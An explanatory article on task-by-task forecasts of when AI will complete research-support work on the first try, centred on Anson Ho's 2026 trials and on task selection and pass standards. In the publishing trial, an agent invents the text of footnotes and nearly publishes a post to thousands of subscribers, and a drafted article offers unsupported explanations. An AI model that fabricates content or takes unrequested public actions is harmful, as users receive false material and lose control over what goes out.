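# Forecasting when AI will complete routine research-support tasks on the first try

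## What a task-by-task forecast is, with a worked case from 2026

A task-by-task forecast estimates when AI will be able to do specific pieces of real work. The forecaster picks a few tasks from an actual job, has current AI systems attempt them, records how the attempts fail, and then gives each task a date by which success is 50% likely. Each task produces something a person would hand over, such as a chart, an article, or a published web page. Most public forecasts about AI concern much larger events, such as the arrival of machines that match human experts at nearly everything, and people can argue for years about whether such an event has happened. It is much easier to settle whether an AI system can move an article from a word processor onto a website, footnotes included.

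The worked case is Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (6 February 2026). Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in artificial intelligence, tried to hand three parts of his job to AI: building a web page for an economic model, writing up the results of a survey, and posting a finished article online. He reports the failures and gives a forecast for each task.

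### A date with a probability attached

The forecaster gives a probability distribution over the completion date T, the date on which some available AI system first does the task to the required standard. F(t) is the probability that T falls on or before date t. For a task that AI cannot yet do, F(t) starts near zero and rises as t moves further into the future. It doesn't have to reach 1, because the forecaster may think AI might never do the task.

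A quantile is one point on this curve, a date paired with the probability of completion by then. The median date is the quantile at 50%. Ho gave two quantiles for each task, a probability for the end of 2026 and a median date. For the web page, he gave 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. That puts a tenth of the probability in what was left of 2026, four tenths in roughly the year after, and the other half later. He did not specify how much later, so a reader cannot tell whether he would be surprised to find the task still undone in 2032.

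A median is easy to confuse with a mode, the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defined both terms in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* after several newspapers compared its old modal year with newer figures of a different kind and reported a delay. Part of that reported delay came from the difference between the two statistics.

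A single date can leave out much of a forecaster's uncertainty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI reaches that level by then. His median is 2030, his 10% date is 2027, and his 90% date is after 2050. Ord worries that most people hear a single year as a deadline and feel free to complain once it has passed. Ho's medians all lie within about three years of his writing, but they call for the same caution because each leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

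First-try success means that the AI's first deliverable is good enough to use without human repair. A forecaster may allow some feedback along the way if the question specifies it from the start. Ho's standard was a product he would want to use in practice. He allowed two rounds of comments on the writing, but no help with the web page or with posting the article.

### Why Ho set benchmarks aside

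Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Ho doubted that benchmarks could serve as leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before jobs do. His example was GDPval, OpenAI's large and expensive collection of professional tasks. GPT-5.2 had already matched human experts on it, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted.

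Ho attributed this to how researchers build benchmarks. They want to run them quickly and often, preferably with automatic scoring, so they tend to choose clean tasks with a definite end. Office work has messy workflows and fuzzy goals. He compared the situation to searching under a streetlight, because researchers track what the benchmarks can easily measure and miss the rest of the job.

I would not lean too hard on the muted economy as evidence, because firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

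Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had already noted that lag in *GDPval* (2025). They also acknowledged that their tasks are precisely specified and one-shot, which is closer to Ho's complaint. Hong, Burnham and Bye later added in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that AIs are sometimes trained for the benchmark itself.

As an alternative, Ho proposed taking work that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does it, and checking again as the systems improve. This method is somewhat less rigorous, because the judgement is subjective and the sample is tiny, but it avoids arguments about whether the tasks resemble real work.

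### The set-up

Ho chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done, heavily favouring his own work. He wanted the tasks to cover abilities he thought AI lacked, such as long-range planning and execution, creativity and taste, so he leaned towards ones that would be relatively hard for AI and mattered to his job.

He then spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, trying to get an AI agent to do it on its own. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Ho deliberately limited his effort to match how he used AI under ordinary time pressure, though he knew that some people, especially programmers in the San Francisco Bay Area, get far more out of these systems than he does. His trials therefore show what a busy and fairly expert user could get in early 2026. A more patient user might have got further with the same agents, and a completion date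 depends on the best available system, so his starting points may have been a little pessimistic.

### Rebuilding a web interface

The first task concerned GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes how the model links investment in computing power, the share of tasks that AI can automate with that power, and the resulting economic output, part of which pays for more computing. An interactive web page lets visitors change the assumptions and see how the projected paths respond. The model has more than forty parameters. A computer solves it with a variant of gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in many small steps. Some of the optional features make the simulation unstable.

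Ho asked for a working replica as good as the published page. He supplied the academic paper, the original web page with its documentation, descriptions of the graphs and the permitted range for each parameter. The code was private or shared with only a handful of collaborators, so he thought it unlikely that the AI had seen it in training. The task differed somewhat from the one Epoch's web developers had faced, because they had no finished page to copy but could consult the model's designers repeatedly.

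Ho used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the attempt. The paper was too long to paste in, so he gave the agent a link. It looked up the equations and fairly quickly built a website that ran. But many of the projections differed vastly from those of the real model, and growth in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, was far too low. Growth also followed an odd path, starting at around 5–6% a year with little automation, falling to 3% as automation spread, and returning to 5–6% near full automation. The page also lacked features, including a mode for comparing two sets of assumptions.

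For this task, Ho could use the trend in AI systems' time horizons. The evaluation group METR measures a system's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes half the time. Ho expected it to reach about a day by the end of 2026, and he guessed that his task would take a person several days. He wasn't very worried about the visible part of the page, but he expected AI to have trouble with the economic model underneath, where a programmer has to study graphs and try again, or with hidden bugs that appear only when many people use the site.

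He settled on a 10% chance by the end of 2026. His median was "late 2027" in his summary table and "late 2027 or early 2028" in the discussion.

### Writing an article

Next Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, to write its own version of one of his past newsletter articles. The article was about a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress during 2025. Ho gave the model the questions, the outcomes and all the results, and linked to several recent newsletter pieces as a style guide. He told it not to look at other issues of the newsletter, so that it would not find the published version. Ho had already chosen the subject, which is a real part of a writer's job.

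The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it left out some of the survey questions. The prose was stiff, and details about who answered the survey came near the end, whereas the published article opens with them.

The draft also explained things without evidence. On Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity competition tasks, the forecasters' median prediction was a score of 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Claude's draft attributed the underestimate to cybersecurity having received less public attention than coding or mathematics, but Ho could find no justification for this. Epoch AI's published article based its explanation on the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many had thought that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores that suggest skill at cyberattacks. This explanation is also partly a guess, as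 the article says, but readers can see the evidence behind it.

Ho thought it unfair to judge only the first draft, since his colleagues comment on his own drafts. He gave two rounds of feedback, with around forty comments of a sentence or two each. The revisions added graphs and links but also introduced new faults, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. The writing was still stilted, with inaccuracies and unexplained terms throughout. The result was readable, but Ho would rather have rewritten the piece from scratch than fixed it.

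He had no trend to extrapolate here, and he called his approach "vibes-based forecasting". Several things pointed to an early date. AI writing had improved greatly in a few years. Some of the worst remaining faults were in data analysis and graphing, where he expected better coding to bring rapid gains. Others came from a lack of information about his preferences, which a model could learn.

But he expected AI companies to focus on the work that would make them the most money. By his count, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Good writing is also hard to measure, which makes it hard to train for.

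Ho found the arguments for slower progress more persuasive. He put the chance of success at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around late 2028 or early 2029, and thought articles that need original ideas would take somewhat longer. His definition of success is somewhat unclear. In the summary table, the article must be good enough to use after two rounds of comments, but in the discussion, the 5% is the chance that AI will be better than Ho at writing these posts, which is a harder test.

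### Publishing an article

The last task was the drudgery of moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, which carries the newsletter. For the website, Ho creates a new branch of the site's code, adds a file with the right labels, pastes in the text, formats the tables and attaches the images. Substack doesn't support tables, so he inserts them as screenshots, and he adds the footnotes by hand because they are lost in copying. The whole job takes him about two hours.

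Claude, using a Chrome extension, could not finish copying the article. It clicked the File menu and reported that no window had opened, although Ho could see one on his screen. It then tried to select the whole document, missed some of the text, and resorted to copying block by block. After Ho restarted it, it scrolled down the page and read the article one screenshot at a time, and he gave up on it.

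ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's agent, first got stuck working out which browser tabs were open. On another attempt, it moved the main text to Substack but mishandled the footnotes. It left some out, ignored Substack's footnote feature, put the cursor in the wrong place, and invented the text of the notes it did add. The cursor also hovered over the button that would have published the post to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't publish it, and Ho stepped in. He describes no attempt at the website half of the task.

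Ho had to weigh AI's very poor starting point in computer use against its fast improvement. He drew on METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. He also thought AI companies had strong commercial reasons to build agents that can operate a computer. Doubts about reliability made him more cautious, which is understandable after the episode with the button.

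He gave a 10% chance that an agent would complete the task by the end of 2026, and only if it could work very slowly. His median was mid-2028. His middling case for December 2026 was an agent that transfers most of the footnotes and attaches the images, but then misses some steps and gets stuck on something trivial.

### The three forecasts together

| Task | What went wrong in the trial | Probability by end of 2026 | Median date |
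|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE web interface | Claude Code's page ran, but many projections were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 (or early 2028) |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Claude Opus 4.5's article still had so many small faults that Ho would have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Claude could not copy the text properly; ChatGPT Atlas copied it but invented footnotes | 10%, working very slowly | Mid-2028 |

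The tasks that people find easier do not always have earlier median dates. Ho finds writing an article much easier than rebuilding the GATE page, but he expected AI to manage the article about a year after the page. He connected this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy. Forecasters who judge tasks by how hard they feel will therefore tend to get the order wrong.

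Epoch has since expanded the exercise. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### Repeating the exercise, and what the dates leave out

Ho wanted other people, such as economists, lawyers and mathematicians, to make forecasts like his. He suggested they pick three tasks they do regularly, ideally ones that fill a large part of their working time, and spend a little time getting AI to attempt them. They would then write down how far it gets and what stops it, and forecast when AI will overcome those obstacles. He asked for many such forecasts because occupations and people's use of AI vary so much, and he did not think his own dates were very informative about people whose work is unlike his.

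He also warned readers not to take his latest median, early 2029, as the date he would lose his job. The three tasks are only part of his job, and he had not tried to find the three that AI would take over last. If AI takes over the three he chose, he can spend his time on something else.

His example was Epoch's podcast, which the staff prepare for mainly by thinking up questions in advance. If AI becomes better at this than they are, the hard part of the work moves to the recording, where the interviewer has to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions on the spot. People often discover such a bottleneck only when they run into it, so a forecaster who expects a job to end once AI can do one of its tasks will usually name too early a year.

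Ho guessed that his work would look much the same for a year or two, and that between 2027 and 2029 AI would take over large parts of what he did in early 2026. He thought he would then move towards managing several AI systems, coping with their stranger weaknesses and working out ideas. He expected this to last a few more years before AI could do the whole job.

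## Choosing the tasks to forecast

Ho suggested choosing three tasks that one does regularly, but the forecast can vary greatly depending on which three one picks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, gave very different estimates of how much remote work AI could do. Graders also judged the two sets of tasks differently, so the choice of tasks doesn't fully explain the gap. Still, a forecast for a whole job requires a list of the job's tasks and a rule for choosing from it.

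### Where to find the tasks

The simplest way to list tasks is to log one's own hours. For a few weeks, the forecaster writes down each piece of work, what it produced and how long it took. The log includes chores that job descriptions leave out, such as adding footnotes by hand. The hours also serve as weights, so work that takes eight hours out of forty counts for a fifth. But the log covers only one person's work, and a few weeks can miss yearly work such as the annual report.

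Hours can also understate how much a task matters. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that researchers interviewed in 2024 described forming hypotheses as quick and implementing them as slow, but both as crucial. A sample weighted by hours will mostly contain implementation tasks. If a short task blocks all the work after it, the forecaster should add it to the sample by hand and report it separately.

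An occupational task list covers far more people than a task log and gives the forecaster less room to choose favourite tasks, because someone else wrote it for a whole profession. However, its entries are usually too general to give to an AI.

The price of commissioned work shows that somebody wanted the result and how much they would pay for it. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth a total of $144,000, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, also reports "dollars earned", the total of what humans charged for the projects that an agent completes acceptably. On that measure, one $3,000 project counts as much as thirty $100 projects.

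People commission work that they can explain to a stranger, so commissioned tasks do not represent a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index along with GDPval and another professional benchmark, APEX-Agents. They found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end. For example, a research assistant may spend much of the week finding out what a colleague wants, which people do not hire freelancers to do.

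For a forecast about one job, the log is the best starting point. The other two are useful for spotting what it has missed.

### O\*NET and research work

The best-known occupational list is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 jobs. O\*NET's own review of 19 major studies of AI and work found that most relied heavily on its data.

O\*NET's tasks are too coarse for research work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) looks at the occupation closest to AI researcher, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Almost everything an AI engineer does would fit that description, so nobody could tell from it what deliverable to ask for or when an AI first produced it. In fairness, O\*NET's makers had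 to cover the entire US economy, and they designed it before large language models existed.

The number of entries for an activity also does not show how much time workers spend on it. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* sorts the task statements into 18 activities and finds 1,732 for analysis and 963 for inspection, but these counts are not labour-market weights. A forecaster who drew entries at random would not know how many hours of work each one represented.

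### What exposure ratings can and cannot show

Economists have mostly used O\*NET to rate how "exposed" jobs are to AI. Sam Manning explains the method in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, an article for the research organisation GovAI. A task is exposed if AI could meaningfully help with it, and a job is more exposed if a larger share of its tasks are. Experts usually rate tasks without testing AI on them. They either judge each task from its description or write a rubric that sorts tasks by traits such as "physical" or "routine".

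This takes little effort and covers the whole economy, so it can reveal broad patterns. Recent studies agree that higher-wage work in the United States is more exposed, and industries with higher average wages have in fact adopted AI more. But individual ratings conflict between studies, so at least some must be substantially wrong.

The ratings also depend heavily on how exposure is defined. In a study published in *Science*, Manning and his co-authors count a task as exposed if AI could double the productivity of the person doing it. *Self-building benchmarks* (Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) cites their finding that language models alone could affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8% of US occupations, but that the share rises to almost 50% with the software that developers will probably build around the models.

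A task can count as exposed because AI doubles a person's productivity, even if the AI never completes it on the first try. This happens when the AI's drafts are always flawed but a person can repair them in half the time the task usually takes. An agent can also do a task perfectly without making it exposed, if the agent costs more than the person.

Manning identifies further limits that exposure ratings share with productivity experiments, in which researchers give AI to some workers and compare them with others. Neither method accounts for obstacles to adoption, changes in demand for the work, or future AI progress. Both treat a job as a set of separate tasks and miss new ways of getting the same result. For example, digital cameras removed the need for darkroom work.

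He proposes having AI systems do a wide range of workers' tasks by themselves and grading the results, which is close to what Ho did on a very small scale. Manning expects researchers would first have to break each task description into much more detailed sub-tasks. Exposure ratings can therefore help a forecaster decide which occupations to look at, but they cannot show when AI will complete the tasks.

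### Epoch's list for AI research

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a more detailed list for one field, AI research and development. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Ho compiled more than sixty tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

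Each category has inputs and outputs. "Run", for instance, might start with a benchmark and the software needed to use it, and end with a set of results. It has three subcategories:

- monitoring runs, which means watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on course;
- hardware operations, which means keeping large computer clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover;
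- inference reliability, which means keeping the service that answers users stable and fast.

The individual tasks sit one level below these. Each has a rating for how much Epoch thinks current AI automates it.

| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews all of it |
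| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Some of Epoch's own office work, though outside the taxonomy, illustrates the scale. Posting an article to Substack would have scored 0 for Ho in February, since the agents only slowed him down. His web searches, for which GPT-5.2 had largely replaced Google, would have scored about 2. Basic charts would have scored about 4 by October, when Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one in a single try and that Epoch had partly automated the step.

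The ratings are best used to sort tasks before a trial. A forecaster can skip the 5s, test the 3s and 4s carefully, and expect little from the 0s. A rating of 4 does not show that AI succeeds on the first try, because the person may still be correcting the output. A 5 may come long after the completion date, because it describes how far AI has taken over a task, while the completion date needs only one system that meets the standard.

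Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and hopes that a better version could provide a trend to extrapolate, such as the share of tasks automated. It also sees a problem with basing task lists on how people work now. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems may share findings with each other in other ways, so the task could disappear without any AI learning to do it well.

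### How the choice of tasks skews the dates

Ho's preference for hard tasks probably makes his medians later than they would be for a typical hour of his work.

Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which are often the ones AI does best. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks agents perform best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. A forecast built on such tasks will usually be too early for the rest of the job.

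A strict filter for gradable tasks can exclude most of the work. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler started with 2,058 core O\*NET tasks from business, computing and management occupations. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what materials and tools a practical exam for each task would require, and kept the tasks whose exams a model could take using text alone. That left 149 tasks, or 7%. On exams for this small subset, average scores rose quickly, from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66% for those released in 2025.

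People also drop tasks from their lists once AI can do them. Hong and colleagues removed the chart-making task from Epoch's evaluation for this reason, so their average scores leave out a task that AI had nearly mastered. This makes sense for an evaluation meant to find what AI still can't do, but it would distort a forecast for the whole job, since each new list would contain only tasks that AI had so far failed. People also do this without noticing. For example, few office workers would now list spell-checking among their tasks.

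Forecasters may also have reason to favor some fields over others. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or by O\*NET, because AI's effects are so uneven and many tasks already don't justify the price of the best models. This is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but it leaves out the tasks that don't justify that price, and a research assistant's week is full of them.

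### Moravec's paradox

The effort we notice in a task is a poor measure of how much computation it needs, so choosing one task that seems easy, one middling and one hard is not a reliable shortcut. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play board games at an adult level but lacked the perception and movement of a one-year-old, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection worked on them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like hard work.

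The paradox also applies to office work. Ho thought that posting an article might be even more prone to it than writing one. Claude first got stuck on noticing the menu, a step nobody would include when listing what the job involves.

How hard a task feels therefore misleads the forecaster both in ranking the tasks and in describing them. It may also be getting harder to guess which tasks are hard for AI. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in AI's abilities are no longer about simple errors, which makes them more difficult to describe. It is safer to choose tasks without regard to how hard they feel, and to use the trials to find out which ones are hard for AI.

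### Splitting and merging tasks

The forecaster also has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. Ho's posting task should probably be two tasks under this rule, because posting to the website mostly involves adding files to a code repository, which suits a coding agent, while posting to Substack means working through a browser.

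Splitting changes the dates. Suppose a task has parts A and B, and the deliverable is usable only if both are right. The whole task cannot be completed before the slower part, so its median can never be earlier than the later of the two medians. If the completion dates of the parts are independent and joining them takes no extra skill, the probability for the whole is the product of the two:

F(t) = F_A(t) × F_B(t)

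Say the forecaster gives both parts the same made-up probabilities:

| By the end of | Each part | Both, if independent | Both, if one obstacle blocks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| 2028 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2029 | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| 2030 | 85% | 72% | 85% |

Each part has a median at the end of 2028. The merged task has a median just after the end of 2029 if the parts are independent, but it stays at the end of 2028 if a single advance would make both possible. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. The median can also be later than either date, because an agent may be able to do each part separately but lose information between them.

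A forecaster who splits work into smaller tasks will report earlier dates for those tasks than for the whole, though the work is the same. Splitting also distorts a simple count of the tasks AI can do. If AI can do four tasks out of ten, and the forecaster splits one of those four into three, the share rises from 40% to 50%, or six out of twelve. Weighting tasks by hours avoids this distortion, since the three pieces together take as long as the original.

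### A forty-hour week

Take an imaginary research assistant whose log shows seven kinds of work. The median dates below are invented for the arithmetic.

| Deliverable | Hours | Chance of being in a sample of three | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo summarising sources | 10 | 75% | 2027 |
| Cleaned data file | 8 | 60% | 2027 |
| Draft article | 7 | 52.5% | 2029 |
| List of corrections to a colleague's draft | 5 | 37.5% | 2028 |
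| Chart | 4 | 30% | Already completed |
| Published web page | 3 | 22.5% | 2028 |
| Agreed meeting schedule | 3 | 22.5% | 2030 |

Sampling three tasks in proportion to hours starts with laying the forty hours end to end in the order of the table. The first task is the one at a random point in the first 13 hours and 20 minutes, a third of the week, and stepping forward by the same amount twice gives the other two. Starting at hour 6, for example, selects the memo, the article and the chart. For each task, the assistant should pull a finished example from the log at random, since the first one that comes to mind is probably unusual.

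If the assistant instead chooses tasks by interest and picks the article, the chart and the web page, these fill 14 hours, or 35% of the week, and leave out the two biggest items. Only the chart has a median date by the end of 2027, which suggests that AI will probably be able to do a third of the work by then. The true figure in this example is 22 hours out of 40, or 55%.

Random sampling by hours removes the bias and gives 55% on average, but a sample of only three tasks can still be well off. With this table, 45% of the possible starting points give an estimate of one in three, the same as the assistant's favourites. Another 45% give two in three, and the remaining 10% give three in three.

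With only seven kinds of work, the assistant would do better to test them all and weight the results by hours. This takes less than a day at the 30 to 60 minutes Ho spent on each task. Sampling becomes worthwhile with a longer list, such as Epoch's sixty-odd tasks. The OECD likewise expects that a regular programme for assessing AI would have to sample occupations and kinds of work, because there would be too many to assess them all.

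The assistant should also keep the original table, because removing tasks that AI has taken over would lower the share of hours with a median by the end of 2027, even though AI was doing more of the job. Removing charts would lower the share from 22 out of 40 hours (55%) to 18 out of 36 (50%), and then removing data cleaning would lower it to 10 out of 28 (36%). A new log is still worth making occasionally, because other work will fill the freed hours, quite possibly checking the AI's charts.

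## Deciding what counts as done on the first try

The research assistant's median dates all depend on what the assistant would accept as a finished memo or chart. The forecaster needs a pass standard, a rule for deciding whether a deliverable succeeds. The choice of rule can move a median date by years.

By one standard, AI reached expert level in December 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, where experts compare AI work with a professional's, and OpenAI called the model the first to perform at or above expert level on well-specified tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Two months later, Ho forecast when he would want to use an AI's work himself, and his median dates ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. The tasks also differed, so the difference in standards explains only part of the gap.

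### Four pass standards

Automatic checks are the easiest standard to apply, and two people who run the same check will get the same result. *SpreadsheetBench* counts a spreadsheet repair as correct only if every required cell is right and every other cell is unchanged. But a check covers only what somebody thought to test. Ho's replica of the GATE page would have passed a test of whether the page loads and failed one that compared its projections with the real model's.

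A rubric is a list of separate requirements, and the score is the share that the deliverable meets. Partial credit shows progress long before the work is usable, so it helps track a trend but does not show whether AI has completed a task.

Under a preference standard, judges compare the AI's work with a person's and say which is better. This suits tasks that depend on taste, since nobody has to write down what makes a memo good. But the result also depends on how good the person's work is, so an AI can win because the person's memo was poor, or lose with a memo that was good enough to use.

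The last standard is whether the person responsible would use the deliverable without changes. This is what first-try success means, but it is the most subjective of the four standards because an editor and a busy colleague may accept different things.

### Why a high rubric score can still mean rejection

The AI data company Surge AI scored the same answers in two ways on its benchmark GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on professional documents. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 25% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher average, 76.94%, but met all the criteria on only 23% of the tasks.

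The gap between the share of criteria met and the share of tasks done entirely right arises mostly because each task has many criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, counts 1,275 criteria in GDP.pdf, or about 13 per task. If a model had an independent 77% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 13 only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 did better because its mistakes were concentrated in some tasks, so others had none. If the chances were independent, a model would need to meet each criterion about 95% of the time to get half the tasks entirely right.

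One missed item can also matter more than all the rest. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* includes a question about which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders, go with mutations in the TNXB gene, and what distinguishes them. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria. It got the genetics and symptoms right, but it listed a syndrome as a separate subtype when the rubric does not accept it as one. This error is in the answer to the main question, but it lowered the score no more than failing to mention easy bruising would have. A reader who knows only that the answer scored 91% has to check all of it to find the error.

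A perfect rubric score may not be enough to count a task as done, since nobody can list in advance every false statement an AI might add. On Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, a deliverable that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an invented citation as an example.

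Scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, vary widely between benchmarks with different standards. The scores come from the Polish news report *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, published by Tabletowo.

| Benchmark | What counts | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | Partial credit | 78.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | Passing automatic tests | 77.1% |
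| FrontierCode (changes to real software) | A maintainer would merge the change | 44.2% |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal assignments) | Every requirement met, no material factual error | 15% |

The legal assignments may be harder, so the table cannot show how much of the spread comes from the standards. GDP.pdf is better evidence because it scores the same answers in different ways.

### GDPval and the preference standard

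OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, another expert from the same occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked the deliverables without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's deliverables sometimes included its name.

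Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. GPT-5.2 passed 50% within three months. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so forecasters who use this standard should say whether they count ties.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two experts as the average of

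1 − |H₁ − H₂|

On this measure, the experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Two people choosing win or loss by coin flip would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is not very high. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* suggested that graders might weigh accuracy, looks and usability differently. Much of this disagreement averages out over hundreds of comparisons, but not when one judge settles a forecast by looking at one article.

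Deliverables that lost a comparison were often still usable. OpenAI had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losses. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the sample was typical, at most about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use, so GPT-5 would have passed over 80% of the time on a loose usability standard, compared with 39% on strict preference.

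Ho's experience with newer models was much worse than you would expect from that 80%. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's graders did not have to put their names to the work.

Today's scores on the same tasks mostly compare AI models with each other. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, judges choose between pairs of AI deliverables, and their choices are converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but the margins of error are about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. The scale is anchored to another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is fixed at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, judges should prefer Opus 5.5's work to that model's about 82% of the time, but a forecaster can't tell from this how often a person would use that work.

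### When the prompt supplies everything

The main objection to GDPval is that its prompts supply all the context, which office workers often have to find themselves. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* attributes this objection to the team behind the GDPx benchmark. In a GDPx finance task, the model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a mock private equity deal. The best model passes 12% of GDPx overall, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a paper from the software company Databricks, also criticises tasks that put an average of fewer than two files directly in the prompt.

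*APEX-Agents* (2026) reports a first-attempt score of 23% for GPT-5.2, which had just scored 70.9% on GDPval. The APEX tasks take professionals only one to two hours, so task length does not explain the difference. But the two benchmarks have different pass standards, so it is hard to say how much the missing context matters.

OpenAI's own experiment better isolates the effect of context. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

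OpenAI acknowledged this limit at launch and promised more interactive versions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described an internal successor, GDPval v2, with long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra had. Longer workflows partly address the objection, but a long task can still come with every file attached, and outsiders cannot check an internal benchmark.

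Giving the agent context is fair if a person doing the job would also be given it. If the research assistant normally gets a two-line email and a shared folder, the agent should get the same email and folder.

### One success or five in a row

A single successful run shows that a system can do the task, but not how often. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the others. Then:

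- pass@1, the chance of success on one run, is p;
- pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is p^k.

If a system has a 70% chance of succeeding on each run, it will succeed at least once in five runs 99.8% of the time, but in all five only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

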